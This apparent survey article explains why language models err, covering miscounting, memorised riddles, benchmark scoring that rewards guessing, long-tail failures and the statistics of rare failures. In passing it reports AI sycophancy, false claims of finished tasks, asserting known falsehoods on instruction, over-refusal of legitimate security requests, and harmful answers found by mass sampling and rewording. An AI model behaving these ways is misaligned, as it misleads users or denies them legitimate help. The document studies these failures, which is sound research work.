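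Tokens can't be the whole explanation for miscounting, however. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models how many items were in a short list, such as four words in brackets. If splitting words into tokens caused the errors, lists of random letters and digits should have been the hardest, since the longest of them contained about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words. Every model did better on them, by 7 to 24 percentage points. (Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.)

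The wrong answers followed odd patterns. Qwen 2.5-32B was right every time when a list had 10 items but only 5% of the time when it had 11. A Llama model tended to undercount. Ait Hou and colleagues then used a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still recovered the right count 85% to 96% of the time. The information was in the network but didn't reach the output, so "represents badly" may sometimes be the wrong description. The models in this test are fairly old, and most answered without reasoning.

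### Inputs unlike the training text

A model may handle a pattern well on the kind of text it trained on but fail when the input differs, a problem called *distribution shift*. For example, Kalai and colleagues suggest that asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier could mislead a model that had seen few similar questions.

Models can do worse on inputs that nearly match something famous than on inputs that resemble nothing in particular, as with the altered puzzles that Malek and colleagues used. One old riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues changed the last word to "Monday", which leaves no puzzle because three days after Friday is Monday. They made 30 pairs of real and altered riddles and gave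 them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning off. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence that memory was responsible than the drop in scores alone, because it links the mistakes to particular pieces of training text.

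All nine models in the riddle study did worse on the altered versions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped the least, and it usually switched to a literal answer when the riddle required one. Better models may therefore make this mistake less often even without extended reasoning.

### When common text displaces the right answer

How often a word or task appears in the training text can also affect a model's answer when the correct answer doesn't depend on frequency. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using tasks with a single correct answer. In one task, the model had to decode a message by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 places, an old internet convention, is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence encoded with a shift of 13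 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 had the same problem with arithmetic. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

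GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the correct answer was, even when the task stayed the same. It decoded 51% of ciphers when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. It also correctly counted 30 letters in one string but answered 30 for a string of 29, a number that is much less common in text.

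McCoy and colleagues had predicted these results from how models are trained. Pretraining rewards a model for favouring common continuations, which helps it predict what comes next on a web page. When the model can't reliably decode part of the cipher, the same tendency leads it to fill the gap with fluent English, whereas a person who lost track halfway through would be more likely to leave a blank.

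Training a model to reason weakened the effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model did almost as well on rare versions of the original tasks as on common ones, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order once every word began with the same letter. When forming acronyms, it used far more reasoning with second letters than with first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%).

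Increasing a model's size also helps. In an experiment in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers inserted special tasks into pretraining text at controlled frequencies, and larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. A larger model can learn a pattern from fewer examples, but it still can't learn an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, if the fact never appears in its training text.

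Models also judge grammar less accurately when the words are rare. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models' grammatical judgments on sentences with the same structure but increasingly rare words. On one set of passive sentences, among the worst affected, the average accuracy of six models fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. Some rare words made the sentences ambiguous, so not all of the drop reflects a weaker grasp of grammar.

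Not every strange preference for one answer comes from frequency. Ait Hou and colleagues did not establish that frequency caused any of the patterns they found, though Qwen's habit of giving an even number for a list of 11 items looks like an example. GPT-6.2 Astra gets nearly all the mathematical and rule-following questions in Humanity's First Exam right on every attempt, so any remaining effect on such short tasks must be small for the strongest models.

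### How far the argument reaches

The Is-It-Valid bound applies to base models that match their source. It does not imply that every language model must hallucinate, a conclusion Kalai and colleagues reject. A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement. A more useful system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, pass sums to a calculator and decline everything else. The bound does not rule out such systems, because their output is nothing like ordinary text, which makes $\delta$ large. Commercial chatbots have also gone through post-training, which can make them less calibrated, so the bound gives no minimum error rate for them.

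However, a model that declines to answer when it is uncertain can lose many correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model had an error rate of 25% when it answered everything. Reducing this to 5% by withholding uncertain answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. This can happen because a calibrated model may assign the same middling confidence to many right and wrong answers, so no confidence cut-off can separate them.

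Kalai and Vempala's original once-seen theorem assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that without this assumption, one version of the bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually becomes empty, which might suggest that enough data could end hallucination. They drop the assumption and show that hallucination depends on *innovation*, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. In their framework, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone will not prevent this. The cautious model that repeats 800 known birthdays avoids hallucination only because it never produces a new statement.

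Their result still depends on another of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that under this assumption a model could discover practically nothing. In science, what we already know makes some untested statements much more plausible than others. They therefore add a *frontier* of statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If half of the statements on the frontier are true, a model that generates them will make, on average, one discovery for every false statement.

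Researchers tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more facts that appeared only once in the training set consistently made more correct discoveries.

This objection seriously limits the once-seen result, though much more in some subjects than in others. The original assumption nearly holds for birthdays, because nothing about a stranger makes one date much more plausible than another. It clearly doesn't hold in chemistry, where a developer who eliminated every risky guess would also lose correct ones. The general Is-It-Valid bound still holds because it makes no assumption about which unseen statements are true. If a model can identify the plausible ones, its $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is lower and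 so is the bound.

Search tools matter more here than any refinement of the theorem, because they let a model copy a fact instead of recalling it. When a chatbot finds a page that gives someone's birthday, for example, it can take the date from the page. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no clear statistical reason for errors when a system can check its answer against a source in its input. They also see a case for consulting a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training text, because a model may lack the capacity to store every reference in that text.

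A web search cannot find a birthday that is not online, and it can return a page that is wrong or about another person with the same name. When the search finds nothing useful, the model may guess anyway, partly because common ways of grading models reward guessing. Search also does not help when a model miscounts a list or half-remembers a riddle, because the question already contained everything needed for the right answer.

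## Why later training reduces these errors without ending them

Post-training removes many of a base model's errors. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that reduce hallucinations, including the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models learn from their training text. Companies have used such methods for years, but their chatbots still sometimes state falsehoods confidently, partly because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know". The remaining failures may also be spread over many rare types, and a change that repairs one behaviour can damage another.

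### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring rules. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing earns more on average whenever it has any chance of being right, so a model gets its highest expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

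"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Right-or-wrong scoring also discourages vaguer answers, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "30 September", even when the model has grounds only for the vaguer answer.

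The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some exams for people do. Suppose we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right, $c$, is above some threshold $t$. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs $k$ points, so answering earns $c-(1-c)k$ on average. This should be exactly zero when $c=t$, which gives

$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \text{average score from answering}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}.$$

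The average score from answering is positive when $c$ is above $t$ and negative when it is below. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or three points. (Kalai and colleagues give two points here, which is a mistake, because a two-point deduction would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.) If a model is 90% sure of a birthday, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Right-or-wrong scoring is the same rule with $t=0$.

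Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state in the question how confident a model must be before answering, so that the same model can guess freely in a pub quiz but decline to answer a medical question when it is unsure. The second is to put the penalties into the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if guessing raises a model's score on every other test.

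The argument shows which strategy is best under a given scoring rule, but not how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from benchmark scoring. Kalai and colleagues did not run an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the effect. Developers also train models on their own rewards, which could penalise wrong answers even if public benchmarks don't.

### How often current models decline to answer

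One widely reported benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise wrong answers. It tests models on difficult factual questions that they must answer from memory. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining earns zero, which is the rule above with $t=0.5$. Scores run from −100 to 100. When the benchmark came out, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, got 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, and the best score on the revised version is now 67.

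Models have improved partly by getting more answers right and partly, in some cases, by abstaining. The two are easy to confuse because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of its answers are false.

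Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares two models that have almost the same score on the original version but differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 50% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 15%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 15% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 7.5% of all questions. GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, so it answered about 19% of all questions wrongly. That is 13 more right answers per 100 questions and about 11 more wrong ones. Abstention need not explain the whole gap, since these are different models, but Gemini 4 Argon also got five percentage points fewer right than Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro. A newer and generally stronger model probably hasn't lost that much knowledge, so some of the drop is likely to come from questions it could have answered correctly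 but declined to answer.

Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, gained more right answers than wrong ones. It got 58% right on the newer version of the benchmark, ten points more than Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%, but wrong answers rose only from about 2% of questions to about 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had hallucination rates of 50% on the same version.

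Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table below shows the published results for three models, rescored with larger deductions for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 is at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 ($t=0.5$) | Costs 3 ($t=0.75$) | Costs 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
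| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of the other two models when a wrong answer loses one point. The three models are nearly tied when it loses three, and their order reverses when it loses nine. The inputs are rounded, so the last column could be off by several points. The models might have abstained more if they had been told about the larger deductions, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the question.

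Not all developers are moving towards abstention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower but within the margin of error. Because that score subtracts one wrong answer for each right one, the extra answers must have been right only about half the time. They made little difference to the score, but they make the model less useful to anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

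So models can be made to guess much less, and at least one leading company has done it. AA-Omniscience is one of nine evaluations in the index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, and the firm credited part of Gemini 4 Argon's rise in that index to fewer hallucinations. An index that rewards fewer hallucinations is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended. These circumstances give some support to the incentive argument, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the index influenced how the company trained the model.

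### Repairing the commonest failures first

Guessing explains only the errors a model makes when it is unsure. Many other types of failure, such as miscounting mugs or misreading riddles, each need their own fix. Developers will probably start with the most common types, so each later fix prevents fewer errors.

An invented example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a model has 10,000 types of failure, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank, so that the second commonest occurs half as often as the commonest and the tenth a tenth as often. Word frequencies in English roughly follow such a law. If a developer completely repairs the $m$ commonest types and breaks nothing else, the share of failures left is

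$$1-\frac{H_m}{H_{10{,}000}}, \qquad \text{where } H_m = 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1m.$$

$H_{10{,}000}$ is about 9.79 and $H_{100}$ about 5.19, so repairing the 100 most common types removes 53% of all failures. Repairing the next 900 removes another 23.5%, which leaves about 24%. Fixing the type ranked 1,001 would then remove about 0.01% of the original failures, but may take as much work as fixing the most common type, which removes about 10%.

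The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If frequency fell with the square of the rank, the same 100 repairs would leave only 0.6% of the failures. If there were 17 types instead of 10,000, with frequencies still proportional to 1/rank, five repairs would remove 66%. The calculation shows only that a long enough list of rare types could keep the total high after many successful repairs. It doesn't estimate how many failures a real developer would have left.

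Some common training methods also provide less signal about a failure as it becomes rarer. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) studies a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. The algorithm compares the answers in each group, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every answer gets the same mark, the group contributes no reward signal. With five answers per question and independent errors, a model that fails 20% of the time will produce a group with both right and wrong answers about 67% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, only 4.9% of groups are mixed in this way, and at 0.1% only 0.5%. The algorithm strongly penalises a lone wrong answer when one appears in a group, but this seldom happens at low failure rates.

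A question that the model always gets wrong also produces uniform groups of answers, so this kind of training can't correct the error directly, though practice on similar questions may help. Developers can sample more answers, pick questions of medium difficulty or write out correct solutions for the model to imitate, but each takes extra computing or labour.

### What is known about real failure types

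Real data suggest that a few types of error account for most failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several attempts to classify models' mistakes. One, ErrorAtlas, sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 sets of questions into 17 categories, and most fell into the few most common ones. In another, which covered 14 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, two types of error made up 86.35% of the failures.

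Those two types, AssertionError and NameError, are named after Python error messages and are less specific than they sound. A NameError usually means that the program refers to something it never defined. But on a benchmark like this, an AssertionError typically means only that the program ran and gave the wrong result. The cause could be a misread instruction, a faulty formula or a forgotten special case, and one repair will not fix all of them. Researchers can make any catalogue short by making its categories broad enough. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat published categories as a noisy stand-in for the underlying types, which nobody can observe directly.

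A more informative measure would be how fast new types appear as researchers examine more failures. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of types grows logarithmically with the number of failures examined, because published catalogues contain only about 8 to 20 categories after 10,000 to 300,000 failures. They also consider much faster growth, roughly with the square root of the number of failures, similar to how a text's vocabulary grows with its length. In that case, four times as many failures would reveal about twice as many types.

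If they are right, there are few types of failure, but finding the last ones requires observing very many failures. Their cautious estimate is that discovering five more types takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and ten more takes about 220 times as many. The published totals can't show which curve is correct, because each gives only the last point on a curve. Testing this would require counting the types in larger and larger samples of failures from one application, a measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues say is missing.

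### When a repair damages something else

The calculation with 10,000 types also assumed that repairs cause no new errors. But the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so an adjustment meant to change one behaviour can also change others.

The best documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI saw the problem within two days. It changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.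 The restoration took about 24 hours.

One of the changes was a new *reward signal*, a score that training pushes the model to increase. It came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

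An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If training uses only the main signal, it rewards the frank answer more. If user feedback gets 40% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training then rewards the flattering answer more, even though user feedback may be improving thousands of other answers.

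OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of each change. Its account is still valuable because outsiders could not have seen the reward signals. It also reports that a small trial with real users had gone well. But OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a bias with one of the reward signals it was meant to check.

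An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would need deeper changes in how companies develop and train models. Later models have become less sycophantic. In Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than the company's earlier models, but worse than Mythos 5 on "wet blanket" behaviour, Anthropic's term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims to have finished a task. However, it was more willing to assert things it had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a developer's hidden instructions asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic does not say that any of the gains caused any of the losses, and some of the losses may be unrelated to the fixes, since developers change many things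 between releases.

Some trade-offs are easier to explain. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests it should have accepted. If a model can't fully tell a criminal's question from a security engineer's, making it more cautious will lead it to refuse more of both. Similarly, a model that abstains more often will give fewer wrong answers but also withhold some correct ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the model has to get better at telling the cases apart.

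Teaching a model facts it lacks can also make it hallucinate more eventually. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* cites research in which improving safety reduced accuracy and improving privacy reduced fairness. According to the report, no framework exists for managing these trade-offs.

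### Repairing a weakness with chosen text

Repairs can also be precise and need few resources. Wang and Chen searched the written reasoning of small open models, after reinforcement learning, for phrases that predicted failure. When OLMo2-1B, which has about a billion weights, worked on school mathematics problems, these phrases included "let's recheck" and "there's a mistake". The model would write that it was checking its work and then repeat itself without making progress. In the larger Qwen3 models, which worked on a wider range of mathematics and science problems, the phrases named particular operations, such as "the inverse of A", where A is a matrix.

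For nearly half of the questions the models failed at least once, they succeeded on another attempt. Wang and Chen therefore suspected that the base model lacked something specific that a small amount of suitable text could supply. They searched the pretraining text of the OLMo2 models for passages containing the phrases and collected 35 million tokens, at most a thousandth of what developers typically use to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They continued pretraining on these passages and then repeated the reinforcement learning unchanged. For comparison, they did the same with an equal amount of text retrieved using neutral phrases such as "step 1".

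The chosen text gave better results than the comparison text in 10 of 11 settings. On school mathematics, adding it before the final stage of pretraining gave a gain of 2.0 percentage points, averaged over three training runs whose results varied by about one point. Most of the other comparisons used a single run, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain better results in 10 of 11 settings. Text chosen using OLMo2-1B's failures also improved Qwen3-4B by 1.9 points on a mixture of tasks, so the weaknesses were not unique to one model.

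The results for individual phrases were very uneven:

| Model and phrase | Answers with the phrase that were right, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, "let's recheck" | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| OLMo2-1B, "there's a mistake" | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, "use Coulomb's" (a law of physics) | 0% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, "the inverse of A" | 0% | 49.9% |

The extra text seems to have helped much more with missing skills than with the habit of pointless rechecking. The comparison is uncertain because the repaired models also used the phrases far more often. "The inverse of A" appeared in 56 answers before and 2,219 after, so the later answers may include easier problems. Even so, this type of failure occurred in all 56 of the earlier answers and still occurred in about half of the later ones.

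The phrases also covered only part of the problem. In OLMo2-1B, a broader set of five-word phrases appeared in about 7% of answers. Those answers were right 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. From these figures, only about 9% of the model's wrong answers contained one of the phrases. Wang and Chen's method is a practical way to find and treat some concentrated weaknesses. Their largest model had seven billion weights, and the method may work better or worse on a leading commercial model.

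### Reliability within one bounded use

Arbuzov and colleagues make the most general case for optimism. They accept that if new tasks, tools and sources keep producing new kinds of failure, no finite set of repairs can cover every possible use of a language model. But a company that uses a model to review contracts only needs it to work on certain documents, for certain users, with certain tools and by a certain standard of correctness.

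They call such a bounded use a *patch*, meaning that the inputs, formats, users, reference material, method of judging answers, rules, length of task and period of time are all fixed. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from reviewing contracts from several. They argue that the same few failures keep coming back within a patch, so a company can list them, repair them and eventually meet hardly any new ones.

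Their argument also corrects the long-tail calculation, which assumed a separate repair for each type of error. A single tool can deal with many types. A model that can run Python code can use it for arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, sorting and dates. Software that restricts the output to a valid format can rule out several kinds of malformed answer. Letter counting is well suited to code, since a short program gives the right answer for any word, as long as the model uses it.

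Arbuzov and colleagues estimate how many repairs a patch needs by assuming that the best $m$ of $C$ repairs remove a share $\ln m/\ln C$ of the serious errors. With 17 types of error, five repairs would remove 57% and ten would remove 81%. They offer this as a planning approximation, and it gives a smaller share for five repairs than the 1/rank law does.

The argument depends on the assumption that the list of failures within a patch is short. The catalogues cited for it come from benchmarks covering many models, and nobody has yet followed one deployed system until new types of failure stopped appearing. A patch can also change without anyone deciding to change it. When a supplier alters an invoice layout, a new law comes into force or customers start asking about a new product, the old list is no longer complete. Under this argument, too, tasks that require more difficult decisions as they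 get longer remain hard.

Still, the general idea is sound, and people make other unreliable components useful in a similar way. A company that uses a model for a narrow task can test it on inputs that resemble the real ones, notice repeated failures and send unfamiliar cases to a person. An absurd mistake by a chatbot that anybody can ask anything does not show that a model is unreliable at checking invoices, and a good record with invoices is weak evidence that such a chatbot is reliable.

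### What could be removed, and at what price

Models still make up facts mainly because developers accept some wrong answers in return for more right ones. Gemini 4 Argon's results indicate that developers could choose differently. But post-training cannot supply an arbitrary fact that is missing from both the training text and anything the model can look up. For such a fact, developers can at best train the model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

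Because of the long tail, some failures remain even after a developer has repaired every type on its list. Each remaining type might be quite easy to fix once somebody has found it. Over an unlimited range of uses, new types may never run out, in which case no amount of effort would complete the list. Within a bounded use they may run out, and the question is then whether the last few repairs are worth making.

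Side effects of later training can make a previously fixed input fail again, or introduce a type of failure that the previous model rarely showed. Unlike a missing fact, these side effects are reversible, because a developer can restore the old weights, as OpenAI did. But restoring them also loses whatever the update improved, so developers will sometimes prefer to keep the updated model despite a known new fault.

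None of these calculations accounts for how much harm a failure does. Ranking failures by frequency would put a miscounted letter ahead of a wrong drug dose that appears once in a million answers. A developer that follows this ranking will reduce the number of errors fastest, but it may leave some of the errors its users would most want fixed.

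## Why failures missed in testing appear in use

A wrong drug dose that appears once in a million answers will probably not turn up in a test before release, because such tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of questions. Users may still come across it within hours. If each query has the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of producing a certain failure, and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is

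$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx 1-e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

For a one-in-a-million failure, this is 0.1% in a test of 1,000 queries, 63% in a million queries and 95% in three million. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures of this kind. (A million queries produce one failure on average. But 37% of the time they produce none, and 26% of the time they produce two or more.)

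According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), post-training makes unwanted answers so rare that tests seldom find them, but they still appear when a very large number of people use the model.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would be very unlikely to see a failure from any given one of these faults, but if the program ran on 5,000 machines, that fault would cause a failure about once a year.

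### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions drawn at random from ordinary use, and it gets them all right. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For $n$ tests, the highest rate we can't rule out satisfies

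$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical *rule of three*, a model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 failures in a million queries. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. Reducing this upper limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. If one of the 1,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 0.47%.

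The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table of how much failure-free use a program needs. The strictest level covers failure probabilities down to one in 100,000 each time the program has to act. At that level, the program must act 300,000 times without failure for 95% confidence, or 460,000 times for 99%.

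### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Engineers call the mix of tasks in real use, with their frequencies, the *operational profile*. Zhao stresses that this profile varies between users, so one model can have different failure rates for different people. In an evaluation Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, about 13% of the answers would be wrong, compared with about 41% if the proportions were reversed.

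Developers can get closer to the real mix by reusing real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to preview how a new model will behave, using anonymised exchanges with real users. In tests on GPT-5 models, the method was right 92% of the time about whether a kind of error would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

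OpenAI also measured failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For 95% of the predictions, the rate in real use was within a factor of about 11 of the rate on WildChat. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100 from one in a million, but not one in 2,000 from one in 10,000. The method also can't count a failure that never occurs in the sampled conversations, so the rule of three still applies when it finds no failures.

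The rule also assumes that test results are independent. Suppose the 1,000 questions are 20 variants of each of 50 originals, and the model gets either all or none of an original's variants right. The 1,000 tests then count as only 50, and the upper limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Real models are seldom that consistent across variants, but they often are when asked the same question repeatedly, so repeating a question adds little evidence about other questions.

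*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a safety system at a nuclear power plant and finds that assuming tests are statistically independent can make the assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long clean record may mean only that all the test inputs were easy. A few early failures can make later successes more convincing, because they rule out the possibility that every test was bound to give the same result.

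Finally, a person or program has to grade the answers and may miss some failures. If the grader misses three in ten, the真 failure rate could be as high as 0.43% even after a clean record from 1,000 tests. That record also applies only to the system that the developer tested. Zhao lists changes that can make it out of date, including new weights, hidden instructions, filters and search settings.

### Failures that appear in one answer out of thousands

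A test can miss a failure even when it includes the right question, because most tests sample only one or a few answers. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

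An automatic judge marked these answers, and with so many of them, even rare mistakes could greatly change the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce harm. But it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can hardly explain the 74.0% unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers.

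Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers often, sample from the altered model and correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original would give it 0.001% of the time. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the average is correct for the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. However, it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

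They also had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in eight million. The estimate for the most harmful of its 25 rewordings was 28%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have badly misjudged how the model responds to this kind of request.

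### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that have not yet occurred, using small differences between the very low probabilities that individual queries will produce them. Two queries may each produce 100 refusals in a row, yet one may be a thousand times more likely than the other to eventually produce a harmful answer.

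Write $p_i$ for the elicitation probability of query $i$. For $n$ queries, Jones and colleagues define

$$\text{worst-query risk} = \max_i\, p_i, \qquad \text{aggregate risk} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

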